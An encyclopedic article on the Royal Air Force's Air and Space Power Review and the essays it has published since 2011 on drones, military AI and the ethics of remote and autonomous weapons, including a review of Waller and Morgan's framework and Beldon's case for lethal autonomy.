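# Air and Space Power Review: the Royal Air Force's journal and its essays on artificial intelligence

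## What the journal is and what it has published on AI

*Air and Space Power Review* (the Review) is the academic journal of the United Kingdom's Royal Air Force (RAF). It has been published since 1998 and was called *Air Power Review* until 2019. The RAF Centre for Air and Space Power Studies, a research unit at the Defence Academy in Oxfordshire, publishes it, and the RAF's Director of Defence Studies, a serving group captain (equivalent to an army colonel), edits it. The Review is intended for policymakers, military personnel and academics, and is free to read online. Much of it covers history, but since 2011 it has also published at least nineteen pieces on drones, autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence (AI).

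The *RAF Quarterly* closed in 1977. In 1980 Tony Mason, the first Director of Defence Studies, started an Air Power Supplement to *Air Clues*, which until then had been mainly a technical magazine. The article *Air Vice-Marshal Professor R.A. ‘Tony’ Mason*, on the website From Balloons to Drones, calls that supplement the Review's "spiritual ancestor". The Review's name changed later, during volume 22, as the file prefix in the RAF's archive list changes from "apr" to "aspr" between numbers 1 and 2.

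### How a piece gets in, and what its appearance means

Authors can submit a research article, typically of 5,000 to 7,000 words, or a viewpoint, which gives more of a personal opinion and is typically 2,000 to 4,000 words. Members of the editorial board review every submission under a double-anonymised system, in which the author and reviewer do not learn each other's identity. The editor knows both names and makes the final decision. The journal charges authors no fee and pays them £250 for an article and £150 for a viewpoint, with some extra constraints for serving personnel.

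A standing panel peer-reviews the journal's essays. In Winter 2025 its members ranged from a sergeant to a retired air commodore, and included the head of the RAF's Air Historical Branch and academics from King's College London, Portsmouth, Hull and Durham. The panel is well placed to judge an essay on doctrine or the ethics of bombing, but it is less clear that it would catch a technical error about neural networks.

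Peter Lee, a professor at Portsmouth, has written more in the Review on the ethics of drones and autonomous weapons than anyone else. He also sits on its board and is one of its reviewers. The rules for authors do not cover submissions by board members. This is not evidence that the journal favoured Lee, and the board lists that name him date from after the essays in question.

In recent issues, including the Winter 2025 issue of the RAF's *Air and Space Power Review* (2025), the editors encourage authors to "challenge accepted norms and offer novel conclusions" and say that the views are therefore the authors' own and not necessarily those of the Ministry of Defence. The disclaimer is broader than usual, since publication does not imply official endorsement even of an essay's factual accuracy. An essay in the Review is therefore good evidence of what an officer or academic thought and of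 what the RAF was willing to print and pay for, but it is not evidence of RAF policy.

Two other publications have almost the same name. One is *Air & Space Power*, an annual magazine that the RAF publishes to explain and promote its work to policymakers, industry and academics. It is easy to confuse with the Review because the RAF lists it under the heading "RAF Air and Space Power Journal", and because Group Captain John Shields, who edits the Review, was also a project manager of the RAF's *Air & Space Power 2025* (2025). James Black's *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* (2025), a three-page article that the research organisation RAND also posted, appeared in the magazine, not in the Review. The other publication is Air University's *Air & Space Power Journal*, the peer-reviewed journal of the US Air Force, whose history goes back to 1947. Its publisher returned to that title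 in 2026.

### The essays on drones, autonomy and AI

The RAF's index of titles shows the subject changing over time. In 2012 and 2013 the Review published ten pieces on drones and military robots, most of them about remotely piloted aircraft, which a pilot flies from elsewhere. In a 2015 viewpoint, James Beldon discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The editors evidently thought well of the piece, because they reprinted it under the 2010s in volume 24, number 1, an issue arranged by decade from the 1950s on.

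AI became a subject in its own right in the journal in 2019. The first issue under the new name carried Waller and Morgan's *Putting AI into Air*, on where AI might outdo a human operator, and Dear's *More Science, Less Art*, a viewpoint on big data and decision-making. Lee's *An Ethics Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) appeared in the next issue, which is part of the 2019 volume, although the University of Portsmouth dates the essay to 1 February 2020. Swinney's *The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2022 and introduces the technology. Morton's *Artificial Intelligence Changing the Nature of War* (2023) is about strategy, and Webb's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is about whether the RAF is ready for AI.

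| Year | Volume, number | Author | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 14, 2 | Clive Blount | War at a Distance? Some Thoughts for Air Power Practitioners |
| 2012 | 15, 1 | Peter Lee | Remoteness, Risk and Aircrew Ethos |
| 2012 | 15, 1 | Rob Wheeler | War at a Distance – An Alternative Perspective (viewpoint) |
| 2012 | 15, 2 | Colin Wills | The Potential for Unmanned Combat Air Systems to Gain Control of the Air… |
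| 2012 | 15, 2 | Andrew Roe | ‘Bugsplat’ and Fallible Humans: The Hi-Tech US Drone Campaign Over North-West Pakistan |
| 2012 | 15, 3 | Nicholas Tucker-Lowe | RPAS and the Ethical Landscape of Contemporary Conflict |
| 2012 | 15, 3 | Kenny Fuchter | The First Drone War: Air Power for Strategic Effect |
| 2013 | 16, 2 | Joe Doyle | Rise of the Robots? Western Unmanned Air Operations in Iraq and Afghanistan… |
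| 2013 | 16, 3 | Damian Killeen | RPAS: Future Force or Force Multiplier? |
| 2013 | 16, 3 | Peter Lee | Rights, Wrongs and Drones: Remote Warfare, Ethics and the Challenge of Just War Reasoning |
| 2013 | 16, 3 | Guy Edwards | Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems |
| 2015 | 18, 3 | James Beldon | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems – Warfare's Best Humanitarian Hope? (viewpoint) |
| 2019 | 22, 2 | Waller and Morgan | Putting AI into Air |
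| 2019 | 22, 2 | Dear | More Science, Less Art (viewpoint) |
| 2019 | 22, 3 | Lee | An Ethics Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems |
| 2022 | 24, 2 | Swinney | The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence: Britain's Bright Future |
| 2023 | 25, 1 | Morton | Artificial Intelligence Changing the Nature of War |
| 2024 | 26, 1 | Webb | Artificial Intelligence – Is the RAF ready?…Are you? (viewpoint) |
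| 2024 | 26, 1 | Jules McBean | Can Uncrewed Aircraft Systems be the Medical Platform Solution in the Forward Environment? (dissertation) |

RPAS stands for remotely piloted aircraft system. The wording of the titles also changes, from "unmanned" in 2012 to "uncrewed" in 2024. The change of subject has exceptions, since Edwards wrote about autonomous and robotic systems in 2013 and McBean wrote about using drones for medical support near the front in 2024. Counting by title also understates the total, because an essay on training or intelligence can discuss AI without mentioning it in the title.

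The contributors on AI from 2019 on are mostly mid-career officers who draw on their own specialties. Waller and Swinney are communications and electronics engineers. Waller's co-author, Phillip Morgan, is a psychologist at Cardiff University. Dear has a doctorate in experimental psychology, and Morton comes from the personnel and training branch. Webb flew the Reaper, an armed remotely piloted aircraft, before training crews for its successor, the Protector. Lee is the only full-time academic ethicist among the contributors.

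The latest essay on AI that could be found in the RAF's *Air and Space Power Review* is Webb's viewpoint in the Spring/Summer 2024 issue. It discusses ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the journal's debate on AI is, for now, more than two years behind the technology.

The newest issue found, volume 27, number 2 (Winter 2025), has no article on AI. Its four articles cover the Railway Research Service, a group of civilian experts who helped choose bombing targets in the Second World War; Churchill and the bombing of the Ruhr in 1943; Britain's thirty years of involvement in Bosnia; and NATO's air campaign in the Balkans in 1999. A prize essay by Squadron Leader Mike Lambert covers the defence of British interests in space. The piece closest to AI is a viewpoint by Flying Officer Joseph Brown on "information advantage", the military benefit of having better information than an opponent. In the introduction,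 Shields mentions two special editions just before this one, for the retirement of Sebastian Cox as head of the Air Historical Branch and for the 85th anniversary of the Battle of Britain. These are presumably volume 26, number 2, and volume 27, number 1, and given their themes they probably contain little on AI.

No issue dated 2026 has turned up, although the RAF still describes the Review as appearing three times a year. It has not always kept that pace, since the archive holds only one issue of volume 23 and two of volume 24. The archive's index of titles stops at volume 25 and its list of files at volume 26, number 1, so an essay published in the last two years may be missing from both. In 2024 the editor of the time, Group Captain Paul Sanger-Davies, announced that dissertations by RAF-sponsored fellows would move out of the Review into a separate online series, the Mason Papers, where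 officers may well be writing about AI.

### Terms that the essays share

Remote control and autonomy are easy to confuse because in both cases nobody is aboard the aircraft. A Reaper's crew flies it from a ground station over a data link. Autonomy means that a machine makes decisions by itself, and it can apply to some functions and not others. An aircraft may hold its course and land without help while a person still decides whether to fire each missile. Lee bases the 2020 essay on this distinction, starting with the existing Reaper and asking how a later version might operate once AI performs some of its functions.

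The "loop" in the essays is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, whereas with a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person steps in. If the operator is distracted or too slow, the first kind of weapon holds its fire and the second attacks. Webb describes British policy as favouring systems with a human on the loop and "meaningful human control", a standard under debate at the United Nations, by which people keep real judgement and responsibility over the use of force. Whether a supervisor has such control depends a good deal on how many seconds there are to step in.

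Autonomy does not require AI, since a sensor and a fixed rule are enough to set off a mine. AI becomes important when a task is too varied for anyone to write down the rules, and Swinney explains how machine learning gets round this. People supply the data, often with the right answers attached, and the algorithm works out the program that they would write themselves in ordinary programming. An artificial neural network learning to recognise cars receives each image as pixel values and passes them through layers of simple mathematical functions to predict whether the image shows a car. It then measures its error and adjusts its weights to reduce it, repeating this many times until the error is small. Nobody has told the network what a car looks like, and its performance depends heavily on the images it was given.

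Swinney, like most of the other authors on AI, separates narrow AI from general AI. Narrow AI handles a specialised problem, such as playing chess or diagnosing one disease, and may do so better than any person. General AI would solve complex problems across many fields and direct its own learning. Superintelligence would go further and greatly exceed human ability in almost every field.

The distinction between narrow and general AI has shifted. In 2019 Waller and Morgan explained it by noting that one machine could match people at chess and another at translation, but no machine could do both. Five years later Webb still classed large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as narrow AI, while reporting that they beat the average person at verbal and numerical reasoning and in some professional assessments. That stretches the meaning of "narrow" considerably, and Webb partly concedes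 this, observing that the definition of general AI has become more demanding as narrow systems have improved.

The essays report other people's guesses about when general AI might arrive. Waller and Morgan described a broad consensus that it was at least decades away. Swinney cites a 2018 book in which interviewees guessed the year by which there would be an even chance of general AI. Their answers ranged from 2029 (Ray Kurzweil of Google) to 2200 (the roboticist Rodney Brooks). Webb writes that estimates "vary wildly" but gives 2029 and 2030, citing Brooks for the second. The 2030 is almost certainly an error for 2200 that the reviewers missed, since the two dates Webb gives are only a year apart.

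## What machines could do in air operations

The Review published essays on what uncrewed aircraft could do well before it published essays on what AI could do for an air force. In 2012, Colin Wills examined the hardest case, the potential of uncrewed combat aircraft to gain control of the air. An air force has control of the air when it can use a volume of airspace for a given time and deny or limit an opponent's use of it. Most other air operations depend on this control, and fighter crews have traditionally been responsible for gaining it.

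Wills (2011), in *The Utility of Unmanned Combat Air Systems*, looked ahead to 2040 and concentrated on situational awareness, a grasp of what is happening around the aircraft. In a later book, *Unmanned Combat Air Systems in Future Warfare* (2015), Wills cautiously concluded that uncrewed aircraft could take over the tasks of military aviators and most of their risks. In the book's chapter *Overview*, Wills thought such aircraft might eventually fly every kind of mission, including refuelling, close air support and "conceivably control of the air in its entirety".

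Britain's own experiment at the time was Taranis, a demonstrator that BAE Systems planned to test in 2013. It would fly a pre-programmed corridor to a search area and identify a target. A human mission commander would then verify the target and authorise a simulated shot. The company expected the flights to help the Ministry of Defence decide on its future mix of crewed and uncrewed jets.

Damian Killeen, then a wing commander, and David Jordan asked in their essay *RPAS* whether remotely piloted aircraft would become the main force or would multiply the effect of a mostly crewed one. They expected the second, at least for the foreseeable future. Britain then planned for a force that would be one-third uncrewed and two-thirds crewed in the medium term. Killeen and Jordan thought the proportions might one day reverse, at a pace that would depend on economics and politics as much as on military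 need.

They reasoned that an aircraft without a pilot can stay up longer or turn harder than a human body allows, but a pilot on board can carry on when communications fail. They also disputed the common complaint that a drone's crew sees the world "through a soda straw", noting that the pilot of a crewed jet also watches a targeting screen during a precision attack. Unlike a pilot in a cockpit, a drone's crew can call more people into the ground station when there is too much information to handle.

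Killeen and Jordan largely excluded drones small enough for a soldier to carry. That was reasonable in 2013, but their fractions therefore leave out the type of drone that has since mattered most in Ukraine. The government, meanwhile, moved towards Wills's view. Janes (2021) reported that the defence minister Jeremy Quin had told the House of Commons to expect uncrewed aircraft to take over the Typhoon fighter's air-to-air role from the mid-2030s, with a new crewed aircraft in support.

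### Speed, volume and access

In 2019 Waller and Morgan looked at the decisions people make in and around aircraft, and asked which of them a machine could make at least as well as a person within about ten years. They found three reasons for wanting AI, which they call speed, volume and access: events move too fast for a person, there is too much information, or no person can get to the place where someone has to decide.

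On speed, they cite laboratory studies of vision. At best, a person takes in the gist of a scene within 20 milliseconds, as measured in neural activity, and detects a particular object within 150. Moving a hand in response often takes longer. People perform worse when distracting objects are in view, or when a second target closely follows the first, an effect psychologists call the attentional blink. They also miss changes they are not expecting.

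A jet flying at 300 metres per second covers 45 metres in 150 milliseconds, which matters in a close dogfight but hardly at all in planning a raid. The evidence about lapses of attention is stronger, because air operations produce the crowded, fast-changing displays on which people have such lapses.

On the volume of information people can handle, Waller and Morgan cite the classic finding that short-term memory holds seven items, plus or minus two, for about twenty seconds. They also cite the psychologist Nelson Cowan, who puts the number nearer four, which would strengthen their case. But they also note that the retina can send up to ten million bits a second to the brain, and they judged that even advanced AI struggled to match human pattern recognition, so they want AI to work alongside people. One example is hyperspectral imaging, which records many wavelengths of visible and infrared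 light and can show up camouflaged vehicles. An AI system could compare such images from many sensors, and the human analyst would spend less time studying them and more time training the system.

In their account, speed and volume make AI desirable, but lack of access makes it necessary, because the place may be too dangerous for people or the aircraft too small to hold a person. Remotely piloted aircraft already solve both problems with a radio link, so this argument for AI holds only where the link is too slow, carries too little data or is open to attack.

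The case is stronger where two of the reasons overlap:

- Speed and volume: new information arrives faster than a person can process it.
- Volume and access: sensors at the scene collect more than the link can carry home.
- Speed and access: by the time a signal has gone to a person and back, it is too late to act.

Waller and Morgan expected air forces to adopt AI early because it works best on problems with a limited number of quantifiable inputs. The air has fewer of these variables than the ground, where vehicles have to steer round potholes, for example. This reasoning is sound for flying, but because the enemy is the main complication in fighting, it is weaker there.

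### The drone that turns for home

Their best example is Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone. When they wrote, it returned to base by itself if it lost contact with its controller. An enemy could therefore turn it round with a short burst of jamming. Once contact returned, the operator would have to put it back on course, and the enemy could jam it again. By doing this often enough, the enemy could keep the aircraft out of the area without firing a shot.

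In the framework's terms, the problem combines access and speed. Nobody is aboard, jamming has cut off the person on the ground, and the aircraft has to act before contact returns. Volume hardly matters while the only decision is whether to hold course. It would matter if the drone had to continue its surveillance, because it could not send its images back and would have to select what to follow without human help.

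Waller and Morgan propose an AI agent that keeps the aircraft on course through momentary jamming and, as the technology improves, through longer interruptions. Coping with momentary jamming does not really require AI, because a timer that made the aircraft wait ten minutes before turning back would defeat short bursts, although an enemy who learned the setting could jam for longer. AI becomes useful when the interruption is long enough for the situation to change, for example if a new air-defence radar switches on across the planned route.

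Even if an aircraft held course after losing contact, someone would still have to decide how long it may continue and what it should do if its orders may be out of date. If the aircraft is armed, someone must also decide whether it may fire on permission that a person gave before the link failed. If losing contact switches an aircraft to autonomous operation, an enemy can choose when human control ends by jamming the link. Killeen and Jordan's remedy, a pilot on board, avoids these problems but puts the pilot in danger.

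A second example is "bonware", an idea Waller and Morgan take from Alexander Kott, a US Army researcher. Bonware is software that defends a weapon system against hacking. It lies mostly dormant until it detects an intruder, and would have to act alone if its owners could not monitor the system remotely. Waller and Morgan ask how far such software should be able to take control of the weapon, but do not answer.

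### From wingman to swarm

Waller and Morgan expected AI-controlled aircraft to arrive in stages, a sequence they borrowed from a 2018 article by Daniel Wassmuth and Dave Blair. The first stage is the "loyal wingman", an AI-controlled aircraft that flies itself but follows a human pilot's lead. With one or two such aircraft, the pilot can still keep track of what each is doing.

In a flock, several AI-controlled aircraft follow one command aircraft. The commander mostly directs the formation but can take control of distinct parts of it. Doing so depends on the quality of the link and on the commander's attention. By Waller and Morgan's figures on memory, a commander could not keep a dozen aircraft in mind at once.

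In a swarm, the AI controls the whole fleet and a person can direct it only as a group. The commander might send the swarm to an area or call it back, but could not take over one aircraft that was about to make a mistake. Anyone who wants a human to approve each attack therefore has to give the AI less control than this definition of a swarm does, or make an exception for weapons.

The United States is at the start of this sequence. Its air force plans to fly jet-powered Collaborative Combat Aircraft alongside the F-22, the F-35 and the future F-47, with tablet-based controls for pilots, according to European Security & Defence's *CCAs, RCs, Loyal Wingmen and Effectors* (2025).

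### From the chessboard to the air battle

The essay's most ambitious claim is that AI will eventually command whole air battles better than people can. Waller and Morgan base this claim on the example of chess. In 2017 a program from Google's DeepMind learned the game in four hours by playing against itself, with no prior knowledge of chess, and beat the leading chess program, Stockfish. They conclude that a machine can quickly surpass human knowledge of a subject if someone can define a clear end state. They suggest that an air battle might be such a subject, with sensor data and the positions of all the aircraft as inputs and "zero friendly force kills" as a possible end state.

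The comparison between chess and air combat is weak in two respects. A chess player sees every piece, whereas much of air combat consists of hiding aircraft and faking others. The goal in air combat is also harder to state than it seems. If the aim is to lose no friendly aircraft, the best move is to leave them all on the ground. A commander accepts some losses to achieve an objective, and the acceptable number depends on the politics of the war and can change quickly.

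The chess program could learn by playing millions of games against itself because the rules of chess are known exactly. An air-battle program would have to practise in a simulator, whose version of the enemy would come from intelligence estimates. If those estimates were wrong, the program might become very good at beating an enemy unlike the real one. Waller and Morgan themselves quote a warning from Kott and David Alberts that AI-controlled devices are less likely than people to detect "a clever deception hidden in the data".

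They offer some direct evidence from air-to-air combat, reporting that AI autopilots had beaten human pilots in limited tests. Kreuzer, writing for the US Air Force's Air University, was more sceptical of earlier work of this kind, describing it as programs and calculations "applied to specific scenarios". That objection is only partly convincing. A program that wins dogfights is useful whether or not it counts as intelligent, though its wins are little evidence that it could run a campaign.

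The essay's arguments for an AI commander and for autonomy on board aircraft are also in tension. An AI commander's advantage is that it can send precise electronic instructions to every aircraft without explaining its intent, but this requires working communication links. The case for onboard autonomy, made a few pages later, assumes that the enemy jams those links. A swarm whose aircraft could coordinate over short distances might avoid the problem, but jamming would hinder a central AI commander as much as a human one.

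Waller and Morgan deliberately leave ethics aside, reasoning that unscrupulous opponents will use AI anyway and that much of the technology comes from civilian industry whatever the armed forces decide. These are good reasons to study what is possible, but they are less helpful for forecasting what air forces will do, because legal and moral limits affect which tasks an air force hands over to AI. Joyce (2025), writing for the Royal Australian Air Force on when fully autonomous aircraft might arrive, calls the lack of clear, internationally agreed frameworks "a significant barrier to deployment". Waller and Morgan also don't exclude ethics entirely, since they make a moral judgement about a commander's duty to the crew when they write that it may become "completely negligent" not to let AI take over a crewed aircraft to evade an attack.

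### Training data and a changing enemy

Swinney's 2022 primer explains how these systems fail, which the framework does not. It calls data arguably the biggest challenge for AI and describes two kinds of error. A model with high bias is too simple and consistently makes the same mistake, like a straight line drawn through points that lie on a curve. A model with high variance has learned its training examples too closely, including their accidental details. It may score 100% in training and then do much worse on new data. Engineers can detect this by testing the model on examples held back from training.

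The standard formula for the average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise that no model can remove

Making a model more complex usually lowers its bias but raises its variance, so the designer looks for the level of complexity that gives the smallest total error. More training data reduces the variance without requiring a simpler model, which is one reason AI needs so much data.

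Swinney's military example is a system that detects GPS jammers from their radio signals. If engineers train it in an empty field, it may perform badly in a city, where many other transmitters share the same part of the spectrum. It may also miss mobile jammers if the training examples were all static. A change of equipment can also reduce performance, as when engineers train an image system with one camera and install another on the aircraft.

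The primer uses "bias" in two senses here without separating them, and each needs a different fix. For high bias, Swinney recommends a more complex model or more input features, which helps when the model is too simple. It would not help the jammer detector, which was trained on data from the wrong place and needs recordings from the city. Swinney sensibly advises, for this example, that people who know the operation should help plan the system from the start.

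Some risk would remain, because an enemy can field a jammer that nobody has recorded, and in war it has good reason to keep introducing new ones. Swinney rightly observes that a trained human operator might miss a new threat too. But an intelligence officer can describe the new jammer to a crew at the next briefing, while engineers may have to collect fresh signals, retrain the model and test it again.

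To use AI, the service therefore needs expertise and data in addition to software. Swinney quotes Lieutenant General Mike Groen, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who said that an air force wanting AI to schedule mid-air refuelling needs experts in logistics as well as in AI. The service also has to protect its data from tampering. A hacker who added altered pictures to a self-driving car's training set could make the car ignore any stop sign bearing a certain symbol, and the same method could work on software that recognises targets. Users often cannot tell which features a neural network relies on, which makes it hard to find a hidden fault in advance or to establish who was responsible afterwards. Swinney proposes weighing the risk of each use with people who understand both the model and the operation.

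### What the RAF has set out to buy

Janes reported that Group Captain Gareth Prendergast, an RAF officer responsible for developing the force, told a London conference in June 2021 that the services were "still in the foothills" of understanding what AI would mean. The RAF's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* of 2024 sets out a plan, with dates, for uncrewed aircraft that have some autonomy and work with other aircraft. It sorts them by how much their loss would matter.

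| Tier | What the RAF expects of it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1, disposable | One mission or very few | In operation by the end of 2024 |
| 2, attritable | Should survive its mission, but losses are acceptable | A critical part of the combat force by 2030 |
| 3, survivable | Too valuable to lose without changing how the RAF fights | No separate date |

By 2035 these aircraft should also work seamlessly with Britain's next crewed fighter, which the Global Combat Air Programme is developing. The overall vision is of uncrewed aircraft "routinely operating in partnership with crewed platforms". This is closer to Killeen and Jordan's idea of a force multiplier than to the replacement of Typhoon that Quin described.

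Parts of the plan match Waller and Morgan's forecast. The RAF wants aircraft that carry out assigned tasks without continuous human control, process sensor data on board and recognise targets automatically. They should keep working when disconnected, which addresses the Global Hawk problem. Remote operators should command more of them as autonomy improves. However, the strategy's glossary marks "loyal wingman" as an outdated term.

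Cost plays a much larger part in the strategy than in the 2019 essay. The RAF expects each aircraft to cost about a tenth as much as a traditional crewed one, so that it can afford to lose some and replace them quickly. Its early analysis suggests that the more capable attritable aircraft may be valuable more for adding numbers to the combat force than for any particular autonomous ability. Having more aircraft than the enemy can shoot down is a separate advantage from speed, volume and access, which are reasons to replace human thinking.

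The first product also needs little of the machine intelligence that the essays discuss. StormShroud, a drone that jams enemy radar to protect crewed aircraft, entered service in May 2025, according to the RAF. The strategy had listed jamming close to the enemy among the likely uses. In Waller and Morgan's terms, this is mostly a matter of access, since the drone goes where a crew would be in too much danger. It arrived about four months after the target date for the first tier, and it fits that tier only if the RAF counts it as disposable.

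The later targets are less secure. The RAF says the 2030 goal depends on further analysis, industrial support and funding, and it had not defined the exact resources when it published the strategy. It also admits that its procurement is slow, that its major programmes cannot adapt quickly and that it may have to do all the training for some of these aircraft in simulators. The strategy also requires that, where possible, staff be able to update a stored aircraft's mission data, a small but sensible measure against the stale data that concerned Swinney.

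Wills's question remains open in Britain. In *RAF Air and Space Power 2025*, Air Vice-Marshal Jim Beck, the RAF's director of capability and programmes, discusses the part that autonomous collaborative platforms "might play" in future control of the air. Other countries are testing the idea. Joyce cites a report that a Turkish uncrewed combat aircraft has hit a target beyond visual range with an air-to-air missile, a task for fighter crews when Wills was writing.

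## The ethics of remote and autonomous weapons

The Review's essays on drones repeatedly discuss whether it is wrong to kill in safety from thousands of miles away, and whether it is wrong to let a machine choose whom to attack. A Reaper raises only the first question, because its crew decides on every strike, while a land mine raises the second even if the soldier who laid it is close by. Waller and Morgan left ethics out of their 2019 essay, but other contributors had by then been arguing about it for eight years.

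### Killing from a distance

Group Captain Clive Blount opened the debate in *War at a Distance?* (2011), warning that a less than ethical approach to remote warfare could affect the outcome of a campaign. Rob Wheeler replied in a 2012 viewpoint that remotely piloted aircraft raise no moral difficulty, and that a commander with the choice may have a duty to use them. Wheeler assumed that the war itself was just, so his argument concerns only how it is fought.

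Distance also keeps the crew safe, and the public has traditionally admired airmen for facing danger. Lee's *Remoteness, Risk and Aircrew Ethos* traces this admiration to the First World War, when Victoria Cross citations praised pilots who fought on with terrible wounds. Lee accepts that a Reaper crew in Nevada faces no such risk from the Taliban, but argues that the crew still needs moral courage, meaning the will to kill or to hold fire as the circumstances and the rules of engagement require. One of Lee's interviewees called unnecessary killing "an act of moral cowardice".

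Critics such as Peter Olsthoorn, who writes on military ethics, feared that distance would make killing easier. Lee replies by comparing the Reaper with the Tornado, a fast jet. A Tornado crew has a few seconds to find and attack a target, then leaves at 800 to 900 feet per second without immediately seeing what the weapon did. A Reaper crew may watch one man for days, learning when he eats and prays and who his relatives are, and it sees the result of the strike in close-up. A pilot who had flown both found the Reaper's targets "much more personal". Lee later called this a "distance paradox" because the crew is continents away from the target but as close to it visually and emotionally as airmen were in the First World War.

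Lee describes two cases from Afghanistan in *Rights, Wrongs and Drones*. In one, a man went out before sunrise and began digging behind a building. The controller on the ground thought he was planting a bomb and started to seek permission for a strike. The Reaper crew disagreed and watched for an hour. They made out farming tools, and the man turned out to be sowing seed.

In the other case, a crew had permission to kill a Taliban fighter who was alone on the screen. Just before the shot, the sensor operator, who works the camera and weapon systems, thought that someone else had briefly come into view. The pilot had seen no one else and pointed out that the rules allowed them to fire, but the crew called off the attack. The RAF later used the recording in training.

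Both stories come from the crews, who are less likely to volunteer accounts of their mistakes. In March 2011, however, a Reaper strike killed four Afghan civilians after poor intelligence from the ground. The Ministry of Defence found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. Long observation can correct a crew's mistake about what a man is doing, but it is less useful for correcting false information about his identity.

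Lee also asks what gives a crew the right to kill. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers on both sides may kill one another because each side threatens the other, whatever the justice of its cause. The philosopher Jeff McMahan disagrees, arguing that people become liable to attack through what they do, not by belonging to an army, and that soldiers who defend the innocent keep their full right to life. Lee infers that McMahan would have to condemn every Reaper strike on the Taliban, since a Taliban fighter cannot threaten a crew in Nevada. Lee sides with Walzer, under whose theory soldiers may protect their comrades without sharing their risk, as long-range artillery crews have always done.

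The inference about McMahan is weak. In a passage that Lee quotes, McMahan lets soldiers target people who are "morally responsible for an unjust threat", and does not require that the threat be to the soldier who fires. A fighter laying a roadside bomb threatens the patrol that will use the road, so a Reaper crew may target him on McMahan's theory too, if the patrol's cause is just. The two philosophers therefore disagree about whether it matters which side is in the right, but distance makes little difference in either theory.

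In *RPAS and the Ethical Landscape of Contemporary Conflict*, Tucker-Lowe was less sure that distance is harmless. In a counter-insurgency, a crew must decide whether it should kill as well as whether it legally could, because a lawful strike may turn the population against the government that the crew is trying to help. People who prize courage may also regard a remote strike as cowardly. But Tucker-Lowe reports that drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas became less unpopular as people began to see them as a "lesser evil" than the insurgents. Hostile local opinion is a good reason for restraint in a particular campaign, but it doesn't show that killing from a distance is wrong in itself.

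Tucker-Lowe concludes that remote control has altered the ethics of war, but that full autonomy would change them fundamentally. A soldier who lays a mine decides long before the killing and never sees the victim, whereas a Reaper crew can look at the target and decides moments before firing. An autonomous aircraft could bring back the long gap between the human decision and the death.

### Beldon's argument for letting machines decide

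Beldon's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* makes the Review's boldest case for handing the decision to a machine. Beldon has also served as the RAF's Director of Defence Studies, a post that includes editing the journal.

The machine that Beldon has in mind did not exist in 2015. It would interpret a commander's intent, read the situation and choose its own course. That is far beyond Phalanx, a ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by fixed rules once someone has switched it to automatic. Beldon accepted that people were still the better judges and argued about what should happen if that changed. The argument has four premises:

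- People in combat often break the laws of war because they are afraid, tired, angry or full of hatred.
- A machine would have none of these failings.
- Machines may one day judge a situation at least as well as people do.
- No law or treaty will keep states from building such weapons.

Beldon concludes that it would then be right to let machines make lethal decisions, and that states should agree on a humanitarian code for them instead of a ban.

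Beldon draws strong evidence of human failings from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who devoted nearly two-thirds of a 2010 paper on ethical machines to people's moral and psychological failures in combat. But soldiers also sometimes refuse to commit crimes. Tucker-Lowe observes that a well-programmed machine would follow its orders and would need compassion to refuse one. Such machines might be more likely than troops to obey a government that ordered a massacre.

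Beldon writes that insisting on human decisions means finding the terror of the Islamic State group more acceptable than a machine that spares a civilian. The comparison fails because terror was the group's policy, and it would have programmed its machines to carry it out. Beldon's better reply is that soldiers commit crimes even in armies that try to obey the law, where a machine without fear or hatred might save lives.

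Whether a machine can judge as well as a person depends mainly on whether it can tell civilians from fighters. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who opposes autonomous weapons, argues that machines cannot interpret human intentions and emotions as people do. Tucker-Lowe reports a related complaint, that a machine can establish only that someone is not on its own side. In 2014 a commission that included retired senior RAF officers concluded that nobody could yet program autonomous weapons to fight on the ground in line with the Geneva Conventions. The commission's chair later wrote in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, that AI can now do the analytic part of a decision to kill, and asked whether it can also apply moral constraints.

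Beldon replies to Sharkey that such objections describe the technology of the day, and the chair's later view partly supports him. Armed forces could also limit where the weapon fights. Tucker-Lowe thought that more autonomy might be acceptable in battles between regular forces in a separate area. A machine that attacks warships on the open sea seldom has to judge whether a person is a civilian.

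*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* sets a lower standard, requiring a machine to do better than the average soldier but not to be perfect. An average can mislead, however, because every aircraft with the same software may make the same mistake on the same day, whereas soldiers make different ones.

Beldon hardly discusses who would be responsible for a machine's errors. A court can punish a person who unlawfully kills civilians, but Defence in Depth's *One to ponder* (2019) asks whom a court could hold accountable if a machine did the same. Tucker-Lowe quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who considers a means of war unethical if it typically leaves no individual responsible for the casualties. The commander, the support staff and the programmer could each blame the others.

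A state could decide in advance that the commander who sends an autonomous aircraft is responsible for what it does. That is fair only if the commander can roughly predict its behaviour, and the Ministry of Defence acknowledged in 2011 that an autonomous aircraft's individual actions might not be predictable. Even when people control the aircraft, no one may be found at fault for civilian deaths. The Ministry cleared the crew after the March 2011 strike, which killed four civilians.

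Critics also fear that governments will go to war more readily if machines do the fighting. P. W. Singer expects that as uncrewed systems spread "we'll become more likely to use force", a prediction that Encounter Books' *Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives* quotes and disputes. Tucker-Lowe found that the link between lower losses and a greater appetite for war is disputed, and notes that early, low-risk intervention might reduce total deaths. The critics' objection often confuses distance with autonomy. Removing the crew from an aircraft reduces a government's own losses whether a person or a machine chooses the target. Autonomy adds to the temptation mainly by reducing the number of operators needed, so that a small force could attack many places at once.

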